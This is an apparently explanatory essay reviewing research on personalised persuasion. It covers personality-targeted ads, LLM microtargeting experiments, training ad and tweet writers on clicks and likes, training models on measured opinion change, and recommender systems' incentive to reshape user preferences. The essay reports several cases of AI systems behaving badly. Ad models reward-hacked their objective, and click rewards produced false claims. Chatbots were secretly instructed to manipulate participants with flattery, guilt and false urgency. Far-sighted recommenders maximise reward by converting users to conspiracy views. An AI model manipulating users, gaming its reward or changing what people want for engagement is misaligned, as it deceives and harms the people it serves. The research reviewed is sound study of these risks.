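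For personality, r is the correlation between the predicted score and the score on a questionnaire. A correlation of 0.40 places about 63 per cent of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50 per cent by chance. People who took the questionnaire twice got scores that correlated at only 0.50, which makes the openness result look better. Later research found similar accuracy. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one meta-analysis with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits, and another with an average of about 0.3. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted income from Likes and status updates with a correlation of 0.43.

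None of this measures susceptibility to persuasion. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that an insurer might stress security to anxious customers and threats to calm ones, but that is a guess at how an ad's effect, τ, varies with personality. To test it, the insurer would have to show both ads to both kinds of customer.

### Ads matched to personality

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three field experiments on Facebook that together reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes, but not by personality. Liking "Socialising" is associated with extraversion and liking "Stargate" with introversion, according to the Cambridge Judge Business School's *How effective is psychological targeting in advertising?* (2017). The researchers could therefore use Likes to reach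 more extraverted or more introverted audiences without seeing anyone's profile.

For a British beauty retailer, researchers wrote one ad for extraverts and another for introverts. The first showed women dancing together, with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". The second showed a woman alone, with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Across this campaign and two others, for a crossword app and a shooting game, ads that matched the audience's extraversion or openness brought up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ads.

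The purchase figure is based on only 390 sales, from over 10,000 clicks on the beauty campaign's ads, according to WARC, a marketing information service. If the matched and mismatched ads had reached equal audiences, a 50 per cent advantage would mean 234 purchases against 156. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the more serious doubt is about who saw the ads.

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. The original researchers chose an audience for each ad, but Facebook's algorithm selected which members of that audience saw it, favoring those most likely to respond. The people who saw the dancing ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one in ways unrelated to the researchers' choice of Likes. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers conceded that such algorithms can threaten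 the validity of field studies, but maintained that the algorithm was unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

Extraverts responded better to the extraverted ad and introverts to the introverted one, so one ad reaching better customers wouldn't be enough to explain the results. But an algorithm that searches for the best audience for each ad could produce a similar pattern by finding more receptive people within a group when the ad suits that group.

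Later evidence supports the general objection. Burtch, Gordon and colleagues examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare ads without a control group. In these tests, 22 per cent of the differences between audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 per cent in lift tests, which have a control group. The imbalance disappeared when advertisers used the same settings, such as budget, targeting and placement, for every version, but only three tests in the sample did this. The 2017 experiments are therefore good evidence that matched campaigns brought more clicks and purchases, but weaker evidence that personality was the reason.

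This may not matter to an advertiser. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) warns against treating such tests as randomised experiments, but advises advertisers to keep using them to predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings. If the algorithm did produce part of the gain, it did so by learning from past behaviour who would respond to which ad, without a theory of personality.

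### How much tailoring adds

Tailoring helps only if different messages work best on different people. If τₘ(x) is the uplift of message m, the most that tailoring can add is

E[maxₘ τₘ(x)] − maxₘ E[τₘ(x)],

which is the average effect of giving everyone their own best message, minus the effect of the single message that works best overall. Suppose that one message moves younger people by 6 points and older people by 3, another moves them by 2 and 5, and the age groups are equally large. The best single message moves people by 4.5 points on average and tailoring raises this to 5.5. If the second message moved the groups by 4 and 1 instead, the first would be best for everyone and tailoring would add nothing, even though the young would still be easier to persuade.

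This question became political after 2016, when reports emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim messages at voters. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) used random assignment to test what such targeting could achieve. More than 23,000 Americans watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or were placed in a control group that read only basic information. The researchers trained a model on the participants' answers to predict which ad would work best on which people. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants the ad predicted to work best on them, the best ad overall, a random ad or no ad.

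Targeting on a single attribute, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Targeting on several attributes together, such as ideology, age and moral values, added no further benefit. The advantage varied widely between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, a co-author, told MIT News that targeting is often worthwhile but is "clearly not mind control".

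Rand also pointed out that a company selling goods on Facebook learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, whereas campaigns rarely learn how people voted. Campaigns can run experiments instead. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 such experiments, with 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. They found that existing theories were poor at predicting which ads would persuade, so campaigns have good reason to test their ads.

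Language models make tailoring easier because they can write a new message for each person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit particular psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, matched messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones, in domains including consumer marketing and politics. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that political ads matched to personality had a small advantage, equivalent to persuading about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage with a pop-up that told people when an ad seemed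 to match their personality. The advantage persisted, which is further evidence that influence doesn't have to be hidden to work.

Tailoring has looked less effective in tests against a strong generic message. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details. Its tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and its best generic message by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.226). Changing the number and type of details made no difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither customised messages nor a conversation persuaded people more than a single generic message.

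The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The humans in this comparison had no personal information, so the result combines the benefit of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 has over a human debater. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which reports the same result as an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of persuasion, nonetheless treats it as evidence that personalisation is decisive.

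Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality altered how much people trusted it, but had no consistent effect on how much they gave to charity. Ratings of a message can therefore be a poor guide to its effect. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations, which are a stricter test. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies and made no difference in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did consistently worse than both.

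If a trait inferred from logs puts people on the right side of the average 63 per cent of the time, messages tailored to that trait will be wrong for the other 37 per cent. Tailoring is then better than sending everyone a generic message, which carries no risk of a mismatch, only if the loss from a wrong message is less than about 1.7 times the gain from a right one.

In most of these language-model tests, the model received a profile and had to guess what would move that person, without any data on what had moved similar people. Tappin's targeting model did have such data, and so do companies that log the response to every message. The null results therefore show that current models gain little from a profile alone, but they are weaker evidence about what a model could learn from a large randomised log. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and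 colleagues, 2025) reports only small gains from personalisation, even with a reward model trained on personal data. The evidence is also limited, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

### Predicting belief change in a conversation

A chatbot's log also contains people's replies to an argument, which might reveal whether it is persuading them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict from a conversation how far someone's belief will shift. The study recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and filled in a questionnaire about their personality, values and circumstances. Participants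 then rated a statement related to their question from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

After five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, participants rated the statement again. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the chatbot had secret instructions to steer them with manipulative tactics such as flattery, guilt or false urgency. Two of these versions had harmful aims, such as making participants more dependent on the chatbot or pushing risky spending, and the other two were meant to benefit them. Some versions also gave the chatbot the participant's profile. The researchers revealed the hidden aims at the end.

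Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down, though the median change was close to zero. Harmful instructions doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. Four language models then predicted each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Correlation when also given the profile | Typical error without the profile (points) |
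|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 21.3 |

All four did much better than chance, but their errors were large. Changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22 points. GPT-4o's error was roughly a tenth smaller than that, and Llama's was hardly smaller at all. Part of the correlation may also come from the first rating, since someone who starts at 95 has far more room to move down than up. Stronger models now exist and might do better.

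Personal profiles, including demographics, personality scores and moral values, clearly improved only DeepSeek's predictions. Llama overestimated how far people would move towards the statement by 2.8 points on average, while GPT-4o underestimated it by 1.3. Predictions were least accurate when the chatbot had a profile and a benign aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. GPT-4o did best, at 0.54, when the chatbot had a profile and a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that blatant pressure is easier to interpret.

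Signs of manipulation in the text were almost useless for predicting how much beliefs changed. The team used prompts from earlier research to have a language model flag deception, unethical strategies or manipulative tactics, and none of the flags tracked belief change. Only a general rating of persuasiveness did, with a weak correlation of 0.14. A conversation can be full of manipulative tactics and leave someone unmoved, so a company can't rely on a filter for manipulative language to tell whether its chatbot is changing people's minds.

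The models in this test were given the person's replies before making their prediction, which a persuader choosing whom to approach would not have. They also predicted how much a belief would change after one particular conversation, without estimating how much it would have changed after a different one. The random assignment in the data makes that comparison possible, but with only about 170 people in each version, even the average difference between two versions would have a margin of error of more than 4 points. Dividing the participants by personality would make it larger. A chatbot company that randomly varied its replies across millions of conversations could measure much smaller differences, but its logs would usually show whether people kept talking or came back, not what they believed before and after.

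## Does training on engagement make a language model more persuasive?

The targeting studies measured how people responded to existing messages. A language model can also use logged responses to learn how to write new messages. Companies have taken this furthest in advertising, where every text has a count of how many people saw it and how many clicked.

### Meta's ad writer

Meta offers advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests variations on their ad text. Advertisers can edit the suggestions, ignore them, or run up to five versions. The tool's early models learned to imitate ads that a larger model or hired writers had rewritten according to instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that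 also learned from clicks.

The clicks came from an older feature that lets advertisers enter several handwritten texts for the same ad. The image, title and targeting stay the same, so any two of the texts can be compared. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner, which produced about 7 million pairs.

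They then trained a reward model on the pairs, using the same formula that the classic recipe applies to raters' choices, the *Bradley-Terry model*. The difference is that thousands of Facebook users, instead of one paid rater, decide which text wins. For a prompt x, a winner w and a loser l, training reduces the penalty

L = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, w) − r(x, l)))].

The penalty is 0.69 if the two texts have equal scores, 0.31 if the winner scores one point higher, and 1.31 if the winner scores one point lower. The team also tried predicting each text's CTR directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

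The reward model picked the winner in about 57 per cent of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Noise in the labels limits how high this figure can go. Suppose that two texts have true CTRs of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent and that each gets 2,000 views. The worse text will come out ahead by chance about 36 per cent of the time, so even a model that always picked the text with the higher true CTR would match only 64 per cent of the labels. A weak reward model can also be useful in training, because it scores a very large number of texts and its random errors tend to cancel out.

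In the last stage, AdLlama wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted AdLlama to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) − α length(y).

Here y is the new ad and r is its score. π gives the probabilities that AdLlama assigns to possible texts, and π_ref gives those of a fixed reference model, normally a copy of AdLlama from before this stage. KL, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how much π differs from π_ref by averaging log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the texts that AdLlama writes. The last term penalises length, because without it the model tended to write ads that were too long. β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

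In the made-up example below, β = 0.1, α = 0.01, and length is the number of tokens (the pieces of text that the model writes one at a time).

| | Reward | Probability compared with the reference model | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ad | 1.2 | 2 times as high | 30 | 1.2 − 0.07 − 0.30 = 0.83 |
| Elaborate ad | 1.5 | 20 times as high | 60 | 1.5 − 0.30 − 0.60 = 0.60 |

The elaborate ad has the higher reward but the lower total, so training favours the plain one. No term in the objective depends on whether an ad is true. The objective penalises drifting because the reward model is reliable only for texts like those it was trained on. The penalty only partly solved this problem, and as training went on, the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, a failure known as *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*. The team therefore chose a version of AdLlama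 from before the decline, using a second reward model and a small number of human ratings.

### What the trial measured

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. Jiang and colleagues compared each advertiser's CTR across all the ads it created in that time to prompt an action, such as a purchase or a sign-up. CTR was about 3.3 per cent with AdLlama and 3.1 per cent with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

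The result is the effect of giving advertisers access to AdLlama, which may differ from the effect of the text it writes. Some advertisers ignored the suggestions, which would make the measured effect smaller. But advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations each, compared with 16.8 in the other group. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often, so having more versions could raise CTR even if the average text were no better.

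The trial measured clicks, not purchases, beliefs or deception. The team regards CTR as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. An ad that made people curious enough to click and then disappointed them would count as a success. The trial also compared AdLlama only with another language model, so it cannot show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do. Still, clicks are actual behavior, and because Meta assigned the models at random, AdLlama very probably caused the extra clicks. In this narrow sense, training on engagement made the model more persuasive.

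The training pairs are weaker evidence about wording than the trial, because Meta's delivery system may have shown the two texts in a pair to different people, as it does in A/B tests. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click-through rate reflects the delivery system as well as the users. AdLlama may therefore have learned partly which texts the system distributes well.

### Other ad writers

Training language models on engagement predates today's chatbots. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) traces the approach to a 2019 system that used predicted click-through rate as its reward. The survey also describes a project whose reward had to include an explicit penalty for unsupported claims, such as "free shipping" and "official site". Without the penalty, the model produced significantly more of them. Such phrases attract customers whether or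 not they are true, so a reward based only on clicks does not distinguish true claims from false ones.

A test at Alibaba compared models with human writers. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained a model to write product titles for a large shopping platform. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which dispenses with the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its penalty is

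L = −log σ(β [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]),

where σ is the logistic function. The penalty falls when the model makes the winning title more likely, relative to the losing one, than the reference model does.

Their first attempt, with 50,000 pairs, failed. The model's titles got a higher CTR than the human ones for only 42.1 per cent of products. Most products had too few views for a reliable comparison. In a separate test, models trained on pairs with at most 100 views picked the winner only 52.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for models trained on pairs with more than 500 views. The team therefore ran the same live test on two groups of users at once. A pair counted fully only if the same title won in both groups, and pairs with a larger difference in CTR counted for more. They also enlarged the training set to 500,000 pairs.

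All the models in the table below are versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, which is about as large as AdLlama. Each model wrote titles for a million products, and Chen and colleagues compared these titles with human-written ones in a two-week live test.

| Training | Products for which the model's title won | CTR relative to human titles |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating a similar successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
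| Imitating the titles with the highest CTR | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO on all pairs equally | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with reliable, large differences weighted more | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Training on clicks took the model from writing worse titles than people to writing better ones, without making it larger. When the platform adopted the method for all its traffic, the advantage over human titles was smaller, at 1.11 per cent. Revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02 per cent, but this is not evidence that people bought more, because a platform that charges for clicks earns more from extra clicks whether or not anyone buys.

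The gain may have come from clearer titles rather than more persuasive ones. Chen and colleagues note that the human-written titles were often stuffed with keywords, while the model's were shorter and easier to read. Some shoppers may have clicked because they could tell what the product was.

### Learning from likes

Researchers at Adobe tried to teach persuasion more generally. For *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024), they collected 180 million tweets by companies and looked for accidental experiments, which were pairs of tweets from the same account, posted within 45 days of each other, with similar meanings but clearly different numbers of likes. After removing replies, very short tweets and tweets with fewer than four likes, they had 1.57 million pairs. They used these to build PersuasionBench, whose tests include predicting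 which tweet got more likes and rewriting the less popular one.

The team trained Vicuna-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to predict likes, to write tweets for a given number of likes, and to turn the weaker tweet of a pair into the stronger. One version also learned from its own explanations of why the stronger tweet had done better. The table's first column of results covers companies that were not in the training data. The second rates the rewritten tweets on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of contests.

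| Model | Picks the tweet with more likes | Elo rating of rewritten tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, before training | 50.9% | 877 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7% | 1187 |
| GPT-4 | 55.1% | 1213 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 1251 |
| 7B model trained on tweets | 68.0% | 1099 |
| 13B model trained on tweets, with explanations | 75.9% | 1299 |
| The original, more popular tweets | | 1357 |

The trained 13B model did better than GPT-4o at both predicting likes and rewriting tweets, but its 48-point lead in rewriting means it won only about 57 per cent of contests. The 7B model also predicted likes better than GPT-4o but wrote much worse tweets, so being able to tell which of two texts will be more popular is evidently not enough to write a popular one.

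The ratings for rewriting also have a serious weakness, because they come from another language model rather than from people. The team had trained this judge on the same kind of data, including the test pairs. A model trained to produce what gets likes on Twitter therefore had an advantage with a judge trained to recognise it. The results for prediction are more convincing, since they were checked against real like counts.

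Singh and colleagues conclude that the skill transfers well to other domains, but most of the evidence is again about prediction. In one test, models predicted whether users would approve of AI-written social media captions. The trained model was right 63 per cent of the time, GPT-4 61 per cent and GPT-4o 65 per cent, and the differences were within the margins of error. The trained model also predicted views and reading time for a company's blog posts about as well as GPT-4 did.

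Another test came closer to measuring persuasion. It used an earlier Anthropic study in which people rated their opinion on an issue before and after reading an argument. Models had to predict the second rating from the first rating and the argument. Training on tweets raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.07 to 0.47, close to GPT-4o's 0.51. But people's opinions rarely change much after one argument, so a model could do well by predicting no change. In the only transfer test that involved writing, adapting a tweet to a different audience, GPT-4o beat every version of the trained model.

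### Do likes measure persuasion?

A model can learn about wording from the pairs only if nothing else explains the difference in likes. Timing could explain it, because an account that is gaining followers will tend to get more likes on later tweets. Singh and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.006) between the time separating two tweets and the difference in their likes, so slow trends are an unlikely explanation. The hour of posting and the day's news could still affect likes, because they can differ as much between tweets a day apart as between tweets a month apart.

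A bigger problem is the team's assumption that tweets from the same account reach the same kind of people. They reasoned that Twitter has no audience targeting, but it let companies pay to promote a tweet to selected groups. Even without payment, Twitter's ranking algorithm chose which users saw each tweet, as Milli and colleagues' study of the feed shows.

The algorithm also affects how many people see a tweet, and the pairs compare total likes, not likes per view. The winning tweet may just have had more views, like the more frequently shown article in the news site example. A ranking system that promotes posts with early likes can turn a small lead, even one due to luck, into a large one. A model trained on these pairs learns what Twitter amplified as well as what people liked. CTR divides clicks by views, which is one reason to trust the advertising results more.

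Even with perfect controls, likes would measure approval, and people readily approve of things they already believe. Someone can like a picture of a phone without the picture having made them want the phone. The paired tweets are also only loosely similar in meaning. In one pair from a university's account, the less popular tweet offered things to do after final exams, while the more popular one recommended ten hot springs nearby. The second tweet may have done better because hot springs are more appealing, in which case the pair teaches what to offer and little about how to persuade.

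### Training on changes of opinion

Researchers can avoid these problems by asking people their views before and after a message, and training on the difference. The largest such project is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to argue for one side. They rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

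The team used conversations from the first experiment to make the models more persuasive in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

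| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model chooses the replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | +1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |

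The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. It helped the commercial models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. The largest difference in the table is between two versions of GPT-4o that are probably the same size. OpenAI had changed the model's post-training, but outsiders don't know what changed, so they can't attribute the increase to user feedback or any other specific change.

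The models' persuasiveness came mostly from the amount of information they offered. Each additional factual claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of opinion change, and telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. But the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points when the reward model chose the replies, and it was 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one.

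The false claims themselves did not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of true ones. In the "free shipping" case, by contrast, the false claim itself is the attraction.

A smaller study from October 2026, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite pattern. It used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost most of its tendency to refuse requests. The study trained this model first on conspiracy websites, then to imitate persuasive arguments from Anthropic's study, and finally, using a variant of DPO, on pairs of those arguments labelled by which had changed opinions more. 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, either from one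 of the models or from a neutral source.

| Text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model after imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after also learning from pairs | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. Preference training on pairs of arguments added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that preference training doesn't work, because the pairs came from the same arguments the model had just imitated and so contained little new information. The results are also compatible with an added effect of up to about 0.06 on the study's scale, which is most of what imitation had added.

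It is also puzzling that GPT-4's texts in the American study had no more effect than the neutral ones, even though GPT-4 had a persuasive prompt and a profile of each reader. In the British experiments, a single written message from GPT-4o moved opinions by roughly 7 points. Given this discrepancy, and because the American study was not preregistered, its results need replication.

The two studies may have got different results from imitation because they started with different models. The British models could already argue competently about politics, and the conversations they imitated came from similar models. The American model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so it probably had more to gain from imitating well-made arguments. The studies also used preferences differently. Choosing the best of 12 finished replies applies the reward model's scores directly, while training on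 pairs has to change how the model writes.

Reinforcement learning can also reward changes of opinion directly, but it needs many conversations, so Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, replaced the human listeners with language models. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to shift a simulated listener's opinion on a seven-point scale. Training raised its average effect over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points, compared with 1.27 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model also improved against listeners it had not trained with. But DeepSeek-R1 moved one simulated listener by 1.81 points and another by 1.06, so it is hard to say what these numbers would mean for people.

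Training can also change how often a model tries to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless persuasive texts made it more likely to attempt persuasion without being asked, even on harmful topics. The study did not measure whether these attempts succeeded. None of the advertising studies tested for this side effect, which would be hard to see in a model used to write ads because every request already asks for persuasion.

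### What engagement data adds

Large language models are already fairly persuasive without training on engagement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between them and humans. Pretraining also gives them some sense of what is popular. When Singh and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels on 4 million training examples, their model still picked the more popular tweet 38 per cent of the time. The figure should have been about 20 per cent if its choices were based only on the false labels.

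Models lack detailed knowledge of how a particular audience responds in a particular place. Product titles from a Qwen model not trained on engagement data did worse than human ones, and GPT-4 could barely identify which of a company's tweets had done better. Human experts often lack this knowledge too. Singh and colleagues found almost no relation between how much a large company's marketers spent on each ad and how many clicks it got. Logs supply this knowledge cheaply and in enormous quantities, and small models can use it to outperform much larger ones on the narrow task in question.

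There is no comparable evidence that engagement data makes a model better at changing minds. Showing this would require training two copies of a model, only one of them on engagement data, and measuring people's beliefs before and after they talk to each. Meta, Alibaba and Adobe did not do this. The clearest gains in changing opinions came from data that recorded opinions, which ordinary logs don't contain. This hardly matters to a company that only wants clicks, because its logs already record them.

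The two kinds of training could still complement each other. A model's influence on a population depends on how many people listen to it and how much it changes each person's views. The British participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with a chatbot. A model trained to keep people talking might solve that problem. But the goals could conflict, because the dense, factual replies that shifted opinions in the experiments may also make people close the app.

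## When does it pay a system to change its users?

A model that learns to write clickable ads appeals to preferences its audience already has. A feed or chatbot that serves the same people every day can also change their preferences, because what people see today affects what they respond to tomorrow. If developers reward such a system for future engagement, it scores higher when its users become easier to engage. A *preference shift* is a change that a system causes in what its user wants.

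### A two-step example

Suppose a feed shows a user one post today and another tomorrow. Post S matches the user's current taste and doesn't change it. Post T matches it slightly less well, but strengthens the user's taste for similar posts.

| Shown today | Chance of a click today | Chance of a click tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| T | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A short-sighted system, which counts only today's click, shows S. A far-sighted system, which counts both, shows T, because T loses 0.1 of a click today and gains 0.3 tomorrow. The number of steps that count is the system's *horizon*. Many systems have a softer limit, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. T then comes out ahead when

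0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ,

which is true for any γ above one third.

The feed takes the loss from showing T only once, but it benefits for as long as the new taste lasts. Even if T raised the daily chance of a click by only 0.01, the gain would make up for the loss after ten more days. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for a simple class of models in which the user has two possible states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward a system can earn after the change is even slightly higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy changes the user.

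Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create another. Suppose a clickbait post, C, has a 0.7 chance of a click today but disappoints the user, so tomorrow's chance falls to 0.2. Its total of 0.9 is lower than that of S, but a short-sighted system would still show C because it counts only today's click. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. With all three posts available, the short-sighted system shows C and the far-sighted one shows T, so neither shows S, which suits the user and leaves their taste alone.

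### Whose preferences should count?

The arithmetic is the same whether T introduces the user to jazz or to conspiracy videos. To decide whether the change is good for the user, someone has to choose whether to judge it by the user's preferences before or after the change. Suppose the feed shows two posts of the same kind, clicks are a fair measure of what the user values, and the changed user would click on posts like S only 30 per cent of the time.

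| Preferences used to judge both days | S, then another like it | T, then another like it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences on each day | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| The original preferences | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| The changed preferences | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |

The original user is better off with S, and the changed user is better off with T. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning no single strategy is best by all the preferences the person might come to have.

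A log contains only the figures in the first row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. If a recommender is trained to maximise clicks over the long term, its reward for influencing users therefore depends partly on the preferences it has created in them. In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He values the first one at −100, but it converts him, and he values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the system maximises its reward by converting Bob, although at the start he would have wanted it never to do this.

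Judging everything by the original preferences has two flaws, although it looks safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers record his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he changes his mind. The method can also lead a system to change people. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then hates.

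Judging by the final preferences is worse, since it ignores any objection the person had before the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. For example, one rule allows a system to act only in ways that every possible version of the user would like at least as much as having no system. This protects every version of the user, but in Bob's case it rules out any action.

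They add that people usually manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. For a feed, comparing the first two rows of the table is already informative. When they give different results, as they do for T, the system's apparent success depends on its own influence over the user. The difference shows that more clicks are not enough to justify the change. It doesn't prove manipulation, since someone who comes to love jazz would produce the same difference.

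### Simulated users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the incentive argument to social media in *Human Compatible* (2019), claiming that feeds built to maximise clicks change people so that their clicks become more predictable. A feed gets more clicks from predictable users because it can show them what they will click on. Someone who always clicks on angry posts about one party is easier to predict than someone who might want politics, gardening or football on any given day, and who will therefore scroll past many of the posts a feed shows them.

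Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues tested the logic on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. They made users choose more consistently when their tastes were near 80 degrees, and more consistently still near 270, so a system could satisfy them more reliably there. Users also shifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. The team then trained a short-sighted recommender and a far-sighted one, and used three measures to score the items users chose.

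| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Far-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

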